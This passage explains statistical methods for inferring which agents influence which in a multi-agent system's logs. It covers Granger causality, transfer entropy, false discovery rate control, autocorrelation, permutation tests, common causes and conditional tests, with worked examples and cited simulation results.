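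The worst case is also far from typical. Statisticians took decades to establish that correlation can push the ordinary procedure's false discovery rate above its target when the tests are two-sided and their statistics are jointly Gaussian, and the known examples exceed the target only slightly. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, describes a counterexample by the statistician Edgar Dobriban in which a 1% target gives a rate above 1.04%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, proved that the worst-case ratio of the rate to the target grows without limit as the target shrinks. At ordinary targets, the excess in Lei's examples is modest. For a 5% target, the main terms of the formula for two-sided tests come to about 5.7%.

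Lei's result is a lower bound on the worst case, so the true worst case could be higher. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, gives an upper bound of order q log(1/q) for a small target q. Unlike the factor of 8.4, this bound doesn't grow with the number of tests, and it requires only that the statistics of the unrelated pairs be jointly Gaussian. Granger statistics are approximately Gaussian when the log is long and the model is correct, so an operator with a long log has some reason to prefer the ordinary procedure.

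The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical logs, but the operator has only one. Dependence between tests can leave that average unchanged and still make a single graph less reliable. Sun simulated 10,000 tests, 10% of them with real effects, at a target false discovery rate of 10%. With independent tests, the share of false discoveries averaged 9% and typically varied by about one percentage point. With correlations of about 0.1 between tests, the average was still 9%, but the typical variation was five percentage points. With correlations of about 0.14, the typical variation was seven points.

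Correlated noise can make the statistics of many unrelated pairs spread out more than usual in the same data set. More false edges then pass, but the total number of edges also rises, which loosens the procedure's threshold and partly restores the ratio of false edges to all edges. This balance holds well on average but poorly in individual cases. It fails in Dobriban's counterexample, where rare disturbances strengthen the false signals and weaken the real ones at the same time.

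Sun also proposes estimating the share of false discoveries in a given data set by fitting the spread of the noise from the test statistics. Across 1,000 realistic data sets, this estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with the true share. Sun's explanation of the stable average assumes weak correlation and a sizeable proportion of real effects, so it may not hold for a sparse graph of agents.

### Corrections need correct p-values

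All these methods assume that the p-values are valid. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines p-values as valid if, for any number c, an unrelated pair has a probability of at most c of getting a p-value at or below c. This must hold at 0.00002 as well as at 0.05, and a test that is slightly wrong at 0.05 can be very wrong at 0.00002.

Kramer and colleagues warn that a seemingly reasonable test can produce an error rate unrelated to the real one. They measure coupling by the largest correlation between two series over 201 lags. If the analyst computes the p-value as though there had been only one lag, it is too small, and a false discovery rate based on it is meaningless. Keeping the smallest Granger p-value from several lags is the same mistake.

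Autocorrelation causes a less obvious error. If high counts tend to follow high counts, 200 steps contain fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. Two unrelated series that both move slowly will often rise and fall together for long stretches by chance. For an ordinary correlation between two long series, the number of steps shrinks by a factor of roughly

1 + 2 × [rₓ(1)rᵧ(1) + rₓ(2)rᵧ(2) + …],

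where rₓ(u) is the correlation of series X with itself u steps earlier, and rᵧ(u) is the same for Y. If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.8 at one step that decays geometrically, the factor is about 4.6, and a log of 200 steps is worth about 44. If either series has no autocorrelation, the factor is one and nothing is lost.

Cliff and colleagues showed that, with limited data, a Granger test often doesn't prevent false positives from autocorrelation, even though it includes the past of the series it predicts. The regression leaves some autocorrelation in the residuals, which the standard tests treat as independent. A test of whether X predicts Y avoids this problem only if the residuals it compares are independent over time.

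They simulated pairs of independent series with 512 observations each, smoothed them with digital filters to raise the autocorrelation, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The false-positive rates of the F test and the chi-square test (the likelihood-ratio test described earlier) rose as the filters became stronger. For chi-square tests between groups of several series, the rate came close to 100%. Adding lags of the predicting series raised the rate further, because leftover autocorrelation could distort the result through each added lag. Longer series helped, but even in this simple system the standard tests needed around 100,000 observations to become accurate. Smoothing agents' counts with a moving average before testing them applies the same kind of filter.

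The standard test can also miss real relations. If one series tends to alternate between high and low values while the other moves slowly, the effective sample can be larger than the number of steps. In one such simulation, the standard test for mutual information, a related measure, detected a weak real relation 4.9% of the time, no more often than chance. Cliff and colleagues' corrected test detected it 15.7% of the time.

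They then tested recordings from brain scans. To make sure there was no influence to find, they paired a region of one person's brain with a region of another's. They prepared 1,000 such pairs, each with 800 observations, using a filter that is standard in brain imaging. At a nominal 5%, the chi-square Granger test gave these false-positive rates:

| Number of lags | Standard test | After prewhitening | Modified test |
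|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the data (about 18) | 16.9% | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| Fixed at 100 | 66% | 83.3% | 6.5% |

A standard remedy is prewhitening, in which the analyst models the autocorrelation of one series and filters it out of both before testing. Here it made the problem much worse. Cliff and colleagues also tried prewhitening on the simulated series, with several models of autocorrelation, and it rarely helped.

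Autocorrelation explains only part of the 66% figure. The chi-square test does not account for the number of fitted coefficients. With 100 lags of each series and only 800 observations, it would find a link in about half of all unrelated pairs even if the residuals were perfectly independent. An F test would correct for that. With 18 lags this effect is small, so the 16.9% rate is a better estimate of the effect of autocorrelation alone. That rate is still more than three times the nominal rate, and in a team of fifty it would produce about 400 false edges before any correction.

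Correcting for the number of tests does not remove the false positives caused by autocorrelation. Suppose autocorrelation halves the effective sample, which gives a false-positive rate of about 17% at the 5% threshold. At the Bonferroni threshold, unrelated pairs would pass about 127 times as often as they should, and the team of fifty would get about six false edges instead of 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a target false discovery rate of 5%, would produce about 75 false edges and 43 real ones, so 63% of the edges would be false.

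Cliff and colleagues' modified test corrects the p-values. It splits the Granger measure into one term per lag of the predicting series, each measuring the predictive information that lag adds beyond the target's past and the more recent lags. The test calculates an effective sample size for each term from the autocorrelation of its residuals, then uses those sample sizes to simulate how large the whole measure would be by chance. It assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise. It also fails when the log is too short for the number of coefficients, but the analyst can detect this because the effective sample size falls towards zero. For an agent log with a strong rhythm, it is a safer starting point than the standard F test.

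### Shuffling instead of formulas

A permutation test gets the p-value from scrambled data instead of a formula. The operator scrambles the planner's series, recomputes the Granger measure from planner to coder, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of results, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. With 999 scrambled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / 1,000.

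The scrambling has to break only the timing between the two series. The coder's series should stay in order, because the test uses its relation to its own past. The planner's series should keep its autocorrelation. Shuffling its individual steps destroys this, so the scrambled copies line up with the coder's series by chance less often than a real unrelated series would, and the test produces too many false positives. Cliff and colleagues cite earlier work in which Granger tests had the same inflated error rates with naive shuffling as with the standard formulas. More data may not help. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows that a permutation test for autocorrelation can have an error rate far from the nominal rate, however long the series, when the series is uncorrelated but not independent.

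An analyst can keep the autocorrelation by shifting the planner's whole series by a random number of steps and moving whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats such shifts as permutation tests designed to preserve dependence over time. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a study of how the brain follows natural sounds and other stimuli, describes two limits. Small shifts preserve part of the original alignment when a series changes slowly, and excluding them leaves too few shifts in a short recording.

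The small number of possible shifts is a serious obstacle for a team of fifty. A log of 200 steps has 199 possible shifts, so no p-value can fall below 0.005, and the Bonferroni threshold is 245 times lower. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% target could declare edges only if it declared at least 245 at once. Even if scrambled copies were unlimited, meeting the Bonferroni threshold would require about 49,000 per pair, or 120 million in total.

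If the operator has run the same team on many separate tasks, a better way to scramble the data is to pair the planner's series from one task with the coder's series from another. Both series stay intact, and the planner in one run cannot have influenced the coder in a different run. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues shuffle whole repetitions of an experiment in this way when they have enough of them (*Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, 2019).

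An operator can also use unrelated series to test the whole procedure, including the correction for multiple tests. Alexandre and Finc ran their procedure on 64 simulated recordings of seven signals with no real edges. It declared a false edge in one recording (1.6%), consistent with the 5% target. Any edge declared in such recordings is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. An operator can run the same test for agents by combining series from different runs into a fake team and counting the edges the procedure declares.

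### Methods for large networks

The simplest approach is to test each pair separately and then correct the p-values. Other methods build the error control into a model of the whole network. *Discovering the Network Granger Causality in Large Vector Autoregressive Models* (Uematsu and Yamagata, 2024) uses a vector autoregression, in which the past of every series helps predict each one, so its tests are conditional rather than pairwise. With 300 series and 200 steps, each regression has more coefficients than observations, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

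One method first fits the model with the lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The penalty also biases the remaining coefficients towards zero, so a correction then removes most of this bias. Dividing each corrected coefficient by its standard error gives a t-statistic. For every possible threshold, the method estimates how many unrelated pairs would pass by chance and divides this by the number of pairs that did pass. It then uses the lowest threshold at which this ratio is within the target false discovery rate, much as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does.

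This version relies on the t-statistics following a normal distribution. A second version instead estimates their distribution with a bootstrap. It multiplies the residuals at each step by a random number, such as +1 or −1, rebuilds the series from the fitted model and the altered residuals, and fits the model again. After many repetitions, the t-statistics of coefficients that the lasso had set to zero show how large t-statistics get by chance.

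Both versions require most of the correlations between test statistics to be weak, which Uematsu and Yamagata admit is hard to verify. For cases where this condition may fail, they offer a third version that converts each t-statistic into an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one when there is no relation. The inverse of an e-value can be used as a conservative p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to these inverses still controls the false discovery rate, whatever the dependence between tests. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof.

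The table shows how the three versions performed in simulations with a 10% target and 200 steps. Each cell gives the false discovery rate, then the share of real relations found.

| Simulated network | t-statistic | Bootstrap | e-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 series, up to 4 sources each | 9.3%, 97.5% | 6.7%, 96.8% | 1.8%, 93.2% |
| 300 series, up to 4 sources each | 10.4%, 89.6% | 6.8%, 87.3% | 1.4%, 78.6% |
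| 300 series, up to 4 sources each, skewed noise | 14.0%, 84.4% | 5.5%, 77.4% | 2.3%, 71.3% |
| 300 series, up to 14 sources each | 9.4%, 50.1% | 9.3%, 50.1% | 1.7%, 39.8% |

In the first two columns, an edge with the wrong sign also counts as false. The e-value version loses some power, but much less than the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction does in the earlier example. Power is low in the last row partly because the simulation gives the extra sources much weaker effects. The coefficient of the weakest source is about 0.08, compared with 0.25 in the networks with four sources. With 300 steps instead of 200, power in that row rises to about 65% for the first two versions.

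These are good results, but the simulated data followed the model exactly, with stable relations and every series observed. The versions disagreed more on real data. For 128 monthly series on the US economy, with a 5% target, the first version required a t-statistic above 2.88 and the bootstrap required one above 4.41. Under a normal distribution, these thresholds correspond to p-values of about 0.004 and 0.00001. The simulations give a reason to prefer the bootstrap here, because it met the target when the noise was skewed and the first version didn't.

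Novelli and colleagues instead use transfer entropy and a hierarchy of tests, taking each agent in turn as the target. The method first selects the useful parts of the target's own past, then searches the other agents' pasts for the value that adds the most information. With fifty agents and five lags, there are 245 candidates. The largest of 245 estimates will look large even if every candidate is useless, so the method compares it with the largest of 245 estimates from shuffled data. It repeats this test with the next best candidate until one fails.

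This comparison corrects for the search over both lags and agents. Novelli and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the Šidák correction when the candidates are independent, and therefore slightly less strict than Bonferroni. At a 5% level, the threshold for each of the 245 candidates is about 0.0002.

After the search, the method removes redundant sources, then tests all the remaining sources of the target together. This gives one p-value per target, so a team of 50 agents has 50 p-values to correct instead of 2,450. In simulated networks of up to 100 series with no links, the proportion of targets assigned a false source matched the chosen significance level. In networks with links, the method recovered most of them, given enough data.

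The hierarchy has a drawback for anyone interested in particular edges. If the combined test for a target fails, the method drops all of that target's sources, including any that are fairly strong on their own. A weaker source of another target can survive because the other sources help that target pass the combined test. Novelli and colleagues expect this to matter most in dense networks where each target has many sources of similar strength, and they suggest a stricter threshold for individual sources to reduce the difference.

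## When pairwise tests recover the true graph and when they fail

Correcting for multiple tests or using a longer log does not remove a false edge that comes from a common cause, because one series really does help predict the other. The same is true when one agent affects another only through a third. The test result is then correct, but the edge wrongly implies direct influence.

Kinnear and Mazumdar (2019), in *Graph Topological Aspects of Granger Causal Network Learning*, proved that, apart from chance errors, wrong edges arise only in these two ways in a broad class of stationary linear systems where the noise in each series is unrelated to the noise in the others. If the past of X helps predict Y in such a system, then either X influences Y, directly or indirectly, or a common cause reaches each of them by a path that avoids the other.

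### Common causes

Suppose a source, series 1, reaches agent 2 after one step and agent 3 after two:

x₁(t) = v₁(t)

x₂(t) = x₁(t − 1) + v₂(t)

x₃(t) = x₁(t − 2) + v₃(t)

Each v is white noise, meaning its value at one step is unrelated to its values at other steps. All three have a variance of one and are independent of one another. Agents 2 and 3 do not influence each other.

Agent 3's series has a variance of 2, half from the source and half from its own noise. Its own past does not help predict it, because the source sends a new, unrelated value at every step, so the restricted regression has an error variance of 2. Agent 2's last value, x₂(t − 1), contains x₁(t − 2), the same source value that reaches agent 3 at time t. The covariance between x₂(t − 1) and x₃(t) is 1 and the variance of x₂ is 2, so the best prediction of x₃(t) is half of x₂(t − 1). This lowers the error variance by 1²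 / 2 = 0.5, to 1.5.

The log ratio is ln(2 / 1.5) = 0.29, about four times the one from planner to coder in the earlier example. With one lag, the p-value is about 0.03 for a typical log of 20 steps, about 0.0003 for 50 steps, and below one in a trillion for 200 steps. There is no edge from agent 3 to agent 2, because agent 2's next value depends on x₁(t − 1), which has not yet reached agent 3, so agent 3's past does not help predict it.

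The operator therefore sees a strong one-way edge from agent 2 to agent 3. Suppose that agent 2 instead produces white noise with a variance of 2 and does influence agent 3, through x₃(t) = 0.5x₂(t − 1) + e(t), where e has a variance of 1.5. If all the noise is Gaussian, the two agents' series have exactly the same joint distribution as before, so no test that uses only these two series can distinguish the two cases, however long the log is. The same ambiguity arises for the software team's tester and reviewer, because the bug reports reach the tester one step before the reviewer.

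The result changes if the source reaches both agents after one step. Their series then rise and fall together, but if the source has no memory, neither agent's past helps predict the source value about to arrive, so the tests find no edge in either direction. If the source does have memory, as in x₁(t) = 0.8x₁(t − 1) + v₁(t), each agent's past gives a noisy indication of the source's current level. Using both pasts then predicts each agent better than using its own past alone, so the tests find false edges in both directions.

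The table shows how much each agent's past reduces the error variance in predicting the other, assuming the tests can use the whole past of both series.

| Source | Delays to agents 2 and 3 | From 2 to 3 | From 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1 and 2 steps | 25% | 0% |
| No memory | 1 and 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Memory of 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Memory of 0.8 | 1 and 2 | 35% | 0.7% |

In the last case, there are false edges in both directions between agents 2 and 3, but the edge from 3 to 2 is so weak that a test would need roughly 1,000 steps or more to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a shorter log, the operator will usually see only the edge from 2 to 3.

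### Indirect paths

Suppose that A influences B and B influences C, each after one step, again with unit weights and noise variances. C's series has a variance of 3, with equal parts from A's noise, B's noise and its own. When predicting C, adding B's past lowers the error variance from 3 to 1, and adding A's past lowers it from 3 to 2. A pairwise test therefore also finds an edge from A to C, but only if it uses at least two lags, because A's effect takes two steps to reach C.

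*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) makes the same point with transfer entropy. The pairwise transfer entropy from the first series to the last is positive, but it falls to zero when the calculation conditions on the middle series. Conditional Granger tests rely on this drop to zero.

The number of indirect edges grows quickly with the length of the chain. A chain of ten agents has nine true edges, but each agent's past helps predict every agent further down, so pairwise tests with enough lags and data would find 45 edges, a precision of 20%. These errors are usually less harmful than those from a common cause, because changing what A does would still indirectly change what C does, whereas changing agent 2 in the earlier example would not affect agent 3.

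### Stars of forty nodes

Mazzarisi and colleagues simulated networks of 40 nodes in which both problems occur. Each node produced a series of ones and zeros, where a one marked an extreme event such as a sharp price fall. At every step, a node either copied an earlier value or drew a new one, with equal probability. In the first network, the *out star*, a central node influenced the other 39. When an outer node copied, it was equally likely to copy the centre's last value or its own. The centre copied only its own values.

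This network has 39 true edges and 1,521 absent ones. Of the absent edges, 1,482 would join two outer nodes, which have the centre as a common cause, and the other 39 would run from an outer node back to the centre. Mazzarisi and colleagues ran two pairwise tests on every ordered pair, the established test for extreme events and one of their own, and corrected both for a false discovery rate of 5%. Both tests were good at finding the true edges. But as extreme events became more common, the established test's false-positive rate quickly approached 100%. At 100%, the graph would contain every possible edge and 97.5% of them would be false, despite the 5% target. The researchers' own pairwise test had a slightly lower but still very high false-positive rate.

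The established test also checks whether X helps predict Y by looking for correlations between Y and earlier values of X, but unlike a standard Granger test, it doesn't account for what Y's own past already explains. In separate simulations of two series with influence in one direction only, it reported the reverse edge 7% of the time when the series had no memory and 99% of the time when they copied an earlier value at half of all steps. The newer test reported it 1% to 3% of the time. In the out star, the established test's error added the false edges from the outer nodes back to the centre.

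In the second network, the *mixed star*, each outer node was randomly assigned either to influence the centre or to be influenced by it. On average, for about a quarter of the absent edges, the first node influences the second indirectly, through the centre. For another quarter, the centre influences both nodes. Both pairwise tests again had false-positive rates well above 5%, except for the newer test when extreme events were very rare.

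A method that modelled all 40 series together had a false-positive rate close to zero in both networks. The simulation favoured this method because the data followed its model exactly and no series was missing. Even so, the comparison shows that the pairwise tests failed because they ignored the other nodes, not because the data contained too little information.

Mazzarisi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that an operator can check without knowing the true graph: a large share of edges that run both ways, and a large number of triangles, in which three nodes are all linked to one another. In their data on US stocks, the graph from the established test had far more of both than the graphs from their own methods. Neither sign is proof, because agents that respond to each other also produce two-way edges.

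### When pairwise tests are enough

Two-way edges can also help to recover the true graph. In the published version of their work, Kinnear and Mazumdar (2023), in *Exact recovery of Granger causality graphs with unconditional pairwise tests*, proved that pairwise tests alone can recover the whole graph under three conditions:

- There is at most one directed path from any node to any other. Kinnear and Mazumdar call such a graph *strongly causal*.
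- The graph has no cycles, so no agent influences itself through others.
- Effects do not cancel in certain ways.

The "true graph" in this theorem has an edge from X to Y if X's past helps predict Y given the past of every other series in the system. It matches the influence graph only if the system includes everything relevant. The theorem also assumes that the pairwise results are correct, as they would be with an unlimited log.

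The proof relies on the difference between one-way and two-way edges. If X influences Y along a single path, no second path can cancel the effect, so the test finds an edge from X to Y. It finds no edge from Y to X, because that would require a common cause with a separate path to each, but such a cause would have two paths to Y, one through X and one around it. If two agents do not influence each other, a common cause produces either a two-way edge between them or none, provided nothing cancels. The operator can therefore delete every two-way edge, and the remaining edges represent real influence, direct or indirect.

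Kinnear and Mazumdar give an example with six nodes and five true edges: 1 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 4, 3 → 5 and 4 → 6. Perfect pairwise tests would find 14 edges, for a precision of 36%. Four of these run both ways between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, because node 3 influences all three nodes. Deleting those four leaves ten candidates, and the next step is to remove the indirect edges among them.

The algorithm then sorts the nodes into layers. Nodes 1 and 2 have no incoming candidate edges, so they form the first layer. Among the remaining nodes, only node 3 has no incoming candidates from the others, so it forms the second layer. Nodes 4 and 5 form the third layer, and node 6 forms the fourth. For each layer, the algorithm considers edges from the nearest earlier layer first and works backwards. It keeps a candidate only if the edges already accepted do not provide a path between the same two nodes.

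| Layer | Nodes | Edges kept | Edges dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | none | none |
| 2 | 3 | 1 → 3 | none |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 3 → 4, 3 → 5, 2 → 4 | 1 → 4, 1 → 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 6, 1 → 6, 2 → 6 |

The algorithm removes the edge 1 → 4 because the path 1 → 3 → 4 already explains it. It keeps the edge 2 → 4, which skips a layer, because there is no other path from 2 to 4. If it considered all earlier layers at once, it would wrongly keep 1 → 4, and if it considered only neighbouring layers, it would miss 2 → 4.

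The same procedure would in principle recover the out star if the test got the direction of influence right. The false edges among the outer nodes all run both ways, while the true edges from the centre run one way, so deleting the two-way edges would leave the 39 true ones. But the established test also produces edges from the outer nodes back to the centre, so every edge in its graph runs both ways and the procedure would delete them all.

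In theory, the operator doesn't need to record the common cause. An unrecorded source that meets the conditions still produces a two-way edge between the agents it affects, and the operator can delete that edge without knowing its cause. A conditional test can't correct for an unrecorded source because it can only condition on series in the log.

### How restrictive the conditions are

A strongly causal graph can have many edges. If 25 agents each influenced all of another 25, the graph would have 625 edges but still at most one path from any agent to another. A team of just three agents can break the condition. If a planner instructs both a coder and a reviewer, and the reviewer also responds to the coder's patches, there are two paths from the planner to the reviewer. The algorithm would find the path through the coder and delete the true edge from the planner to the reviewer. If the coder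 also responds to the reviewer's comments, the graph has a cycle, and the algorithm may delete both edges between the coder and the reviewer.

Kinnear and Mazumdar point to gene regulation, where the first condition may nearly hold. Only one edge violates it in a published network for the bacterium *E. coli*, and a much larger yeast network looks similar.

The condition on cancellation excludes the delayed source with no memory, which produces a false edge in only one direction. The algorithm would accept that edge as real influence. Kinnear and Mazumdar argue that such cases are rare because in most linear systems, the effect of one series on another never dies out. Each agent's past then holds some trace of the common cause, and the false edge runs in both directions.

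This argument is more reliable for a mathematical model than for a log of limited length. In the last row of the earlier table, the source has plenty of memory and the condition holds, but the reverse edge reduces the error by only 0.7%. An operator with a few hundred steps of data would probably miss it and keep the false edge. When a common cause reaches two agents at different times, deleting two-way edges is unreliable unless the operator has enough data to detect the weaker direction.

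### Simulations with fifty nodes

In a supplement to the published article, Kinnear and Mazumdar (2023) describe a version of the algorithm for real data that differs from the one in the theorem. It tests every pair with up to ten lags and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% target for the false discovery rate. If both directions pass, the algorithm keeps the stronger one as a candidate instead of deleting the pair. It then adds candidates to the graph, strongest first within each layer, and rejects any that would create a second path between two nodes.

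This changes how the algorithm handles common causes. Suppose node 1 influences nodes 2 and 3, and the tests also find a false edge from 2 to 3. Once the algorithm accepts 1 → 2 and 1 → 3, it rejects 2 → 3, because that edge would create a second path from 1 to 3. If node 1 is missing from the log, the algorithm finds no second path and keeps the false edge. The version for real data therefore loses the theoretical protection against unrecorded causes.

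Kinnear and Mazumdar tested the pairwise method on simulated networks of 50 nodes, with Gaussian noise and random linear filters as the edges. They compared it with the adaptive lasso, a version of the lasso that penalises some coefficients more than others. The lasso is a conditional method because it predicts each series from the past of all the others. The table gives the results from the 2019 version of the paper for 250 time steps, averaged over 100 simulations. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect graph and 0 for one no better than random.

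| Simulated graph | True edges (about) | False share: pairwise, lasso | Score: pairwise, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly causal | 49 | 6%, 29% | 0.81, 0.70 |
| Random without cycles, equally sparse | 49 | 7%, 30% | 0.76, 0.68 |
| Random without cycles, twice as many edges | 98 | 16%, 32% | 0.57, 0.55 |
| Random without cycles, dense | 392 | 46%, 48% | 0.15, 0.18 |

The scores and the shares of declared edges that were false together imply that both methods found about 70% of the true edges in the strongly causal graphs, so the pairwise method did better because it declared fewer false edges. It did almost as well on sparse random graphs that did not strictly meet the condition. On the dense graphs, nearly half of the edges it declared were false, and it found only about 7% of the true ones, compared with roughly 11% for the lasso. The algorithm never accepts a second path between two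 nodes, so it cannot reproduce a graph in which many pairs of nodes have more than one path between them.

With 1,250 steps, 7% of the edges the pairwise method declared on strongly causal graphs were false, while the lasso's share rose to 41%. The lasso did worse with five times as much data, so it was probably poorly tuned for the task, and this comparison is weak evidence against conditional methods in general. The simulations also recorded every node, so they show that the algorithm can remove false edges when the common causes are in the log, but they don't test it when those causes are missing.

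The pairwise method's clearest practical advantage is speed. Kinnear and Mazumdar used it to estimate graphs of more than 1,500 nodes, with over two million possible edges, from 500 time steps of data. More than 90% of the computing time goes into the pairwise tests, which many machines can run in parallel.

### Real influences that cancel or fade

Pairwise tests can also miss influences that exist. Suppose agent 1 asks agent 3 for more work, and the same request leads agent 2 to pass less work on to agent 3:

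x₂(t) = −x₁(t − 1) + v₂(t)

x₃(t) = x₂(t − 1) + x₁(t − 2) + v₃(t)

Substituting the first line into the second gives x₃(t) = v₂(t − 1) + v₃(t). Agent 1 no longer appears in this equation, so its past does not help predict agent 3, even though agent 1 influences agent 3 directly. Kinnear and Mazumdar use this example, with an arbitrary weight in place of 1, to show that a pairwise test can miss a direct edge. The graph is not strongly causal because there are two paths from agent 1 to agent 3.

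Effects can partly cancel without the coincidence that exact cancellation requires. If the direct effect has a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, adding agent 1's past in a pairwise test lowers the error variance from 2.04 to 2.00, or 2%. When the test also includes agent 2's past, adding agent 1's past lowers the error variance from 1.32 to 1.00, or 24%. Effects may well partly offset each other in a team that has a fixed amount of work to share.

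The strength of an edge in a pairwise test also depends on the rest of the network. *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs* (Novelli, Atay and colleagues, 2020) derives an approximate formula for linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the results also apply to Granger tests. When all the weights are small, the transfer entropy from X to Y is close to half the square of the weight on the edge from X to Y. It is larger if many other nodes influence X and smaller if many others influence Y. Common causes and additional paths can raise or lower it, depending on the signs of the weights.

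For example, suppose one agent influences another with a weight of 0.3, and both series have a noise variance of one. If nothing else influences the receiving agent, adding the influencing agent's past lowers the error variance from 1.09 to 1, a log ratio of 0.086. If ten agents influence it with that same weight, adding the past of one of them lowers the variance from 1.90 to 1.81, a log ratio of 0.049, and the operator would need a record about 1.8 times as long to detect the influence equally well. If the receiving agent has only one influence but the influencing agent itself has nine, the influencing agent's series varies more and the log ratio rises to 0.151.

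Novelli and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 10,000 simulated networks of 100 nodes, each with a few highly connected hubs. Every edge had the same weight and ran in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from the hubs to the other nodes than in the reverse direction. A single threshold will therefore tend to keep the edges that leave a hub and remove the ones that enter it. An operator could then wrongly conclude that a coordinating agent directs the team without responding to it.

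### Joint effects

No pairwise test, linear or not, can detect some influences. Suppose a referee agent acts only when two reviewers disagree, so its action is the exclusive-or of their votes. Each reviewer approves half the time, independently of the other. Knowing one reviewer's vote does not help predict the referee's next action, because the other reviewer is equally likely to agree or disagree, even though the two votes together determine that action.

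James and colleagues worked out this case for time series. The pairwise transfer entropy from each input to the target is zero, but conditioning on the other input's past raises it to one bit, the maximum possible. Changing either vote while the other stays the same reverses the referee's action, so the influence graph has two edges into the referee, both of which are missing from the pairwise graph.

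Partial information decomposition, which Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, helps explain this. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into three parts. Unique information comes from one source alone, redundant information is available from either source, and synergistic information is available only from both together. A pairwise measure picks up the unique and redundant parts. Conditioning on the other source removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part.

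The decomposition explains two of the errors in pairwise graphs. In the delayed common cause example, everything that agent 2's past reveals about agent 3 is also in the source. This information is redundant, and the pairwise test produces a false edge from it. In the referee example, all the information is synergistic, so the pairwise test detects no influence.

The complete failure depends on both votes being evenly balanced. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, calculated what happens when they are not. In terms of the reviewers, their figures are:

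| Approval rates of the two reviewers | Bits from first vote alone | Bits from second vote alone | Bits from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50% and 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% and 80% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the second reviewer usually approves, so the referee usually acts when the first reviewer rejects. The first vote now helps predict the referee's action, but the second vote on its own still doesn't, because the first reviewer remains equally likely to approve or reject. A pairwise graph would show only one edge into the referee, from the first reviewer, although the two reviewers have identical roles.

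Researchers disagree about what the correct graph should look like. James and colleagues argue that the information belongs to neither input alone, and that a graph with edges between pairs of nodes is the wrong kind of model for such a system. Kořenek and colleagues propose drawing one *hyperlink* from both inputs to the target. They would draw an ordinary edge from an input only if it carries information about the target no matter which other series the calculation includes. Under that rule, neither reviewer in the first row gets an ordinary edge. Two ordinary edges, with a note that the effect of each vote depends on the other, are more useful to an operator who wants to know what would happen if one reviewer voted differently.

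Kořenek and colleagues point out that forcing one input to a fixed value does not change how often the target acts when the other input is evenly balanced. An operator who made one reviewer approve everything would see the referee act as often as before, and could wrongly conclude that the reviewer has no influence. To detect the influence, the experiment has to hold the other reviewer's vote fixed or compare cases in which that vote was the same.

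Groups of AI agents show some evidence of joint effects. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten language-model agents each proposed a number, aiming for a total that matched a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's proposals and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The present states of two agents together carried information about their joint future that neither state carried alone, and this synergy was significantly above zero. The feedback depended on the sum of all ten proposals, so the task's rules may have created much of the synergy. The result does not show that particular agents influenced one another.

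Searching for joint effects requires many more tests. A team of fifty has 2,450 ordered pairs, but testing every pair of sources against every possible target takes 58,800 tests, which would put the Bonferroni threshold below one in a million. Many conditional methods avoid this by first looking for sources that are informative on their own, but Kořenek and colleagues warn that such a search may stop before it finds an exclusive-or. Even all 58,800 tests would miss the influence of three evenly balanced reviewers on an agent that acts when an odd number of them approve, because knowing any two of the votes doesn't help predict whether the agent acts.

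## Conditioning on the other series, and how well known networks are recovered

A conditional Granger test avoids many of the errors of pairwise tests by including the past of every other recorded series in both predictions. To test the edge from planner to coder, the operator first predicts the coder's output from the past of all the agents. The operator then leaves out the planner's past and measures how much worse the prediction gets. With N series and m lags, the statistic is

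F = [(S − S′) / m] / [S′ / (n − Nm − 1)],

where S is the sum of squared errors without the planner's past and S′ is the sum with it.

In the earlier chain from A to B to C, the false direct edge from A to C disappears when both predictions include B's past, because the error variance for C is then 1 with or without A's past. The false edge from agent 2 to agent 3 also disappears when both predictions include the past of their common source. If the operator logs the bug reports, including them in both predictions removes the false edge from tester to reviewer too.

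The test has to include enough lags of the common cause. Agent 3 responds to the source's value from two steps earlier, so a conditional test with only one lag would not weaken the false edge.

### What conditioning costs

With 20 agents and three lags, the conditional regression for each target has 61 coefficients, three for each agent and one constant, while a pairwise regression has seven. A run of 50 steps gives 47 usable observations. That is too few for the conditional regression, which can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, but it leaves the pairwise test 40 residual degrees of freedom. A run of 100 steps makes the conditional test possible, but with only 36 residual degrees of freedom from 97 observations.

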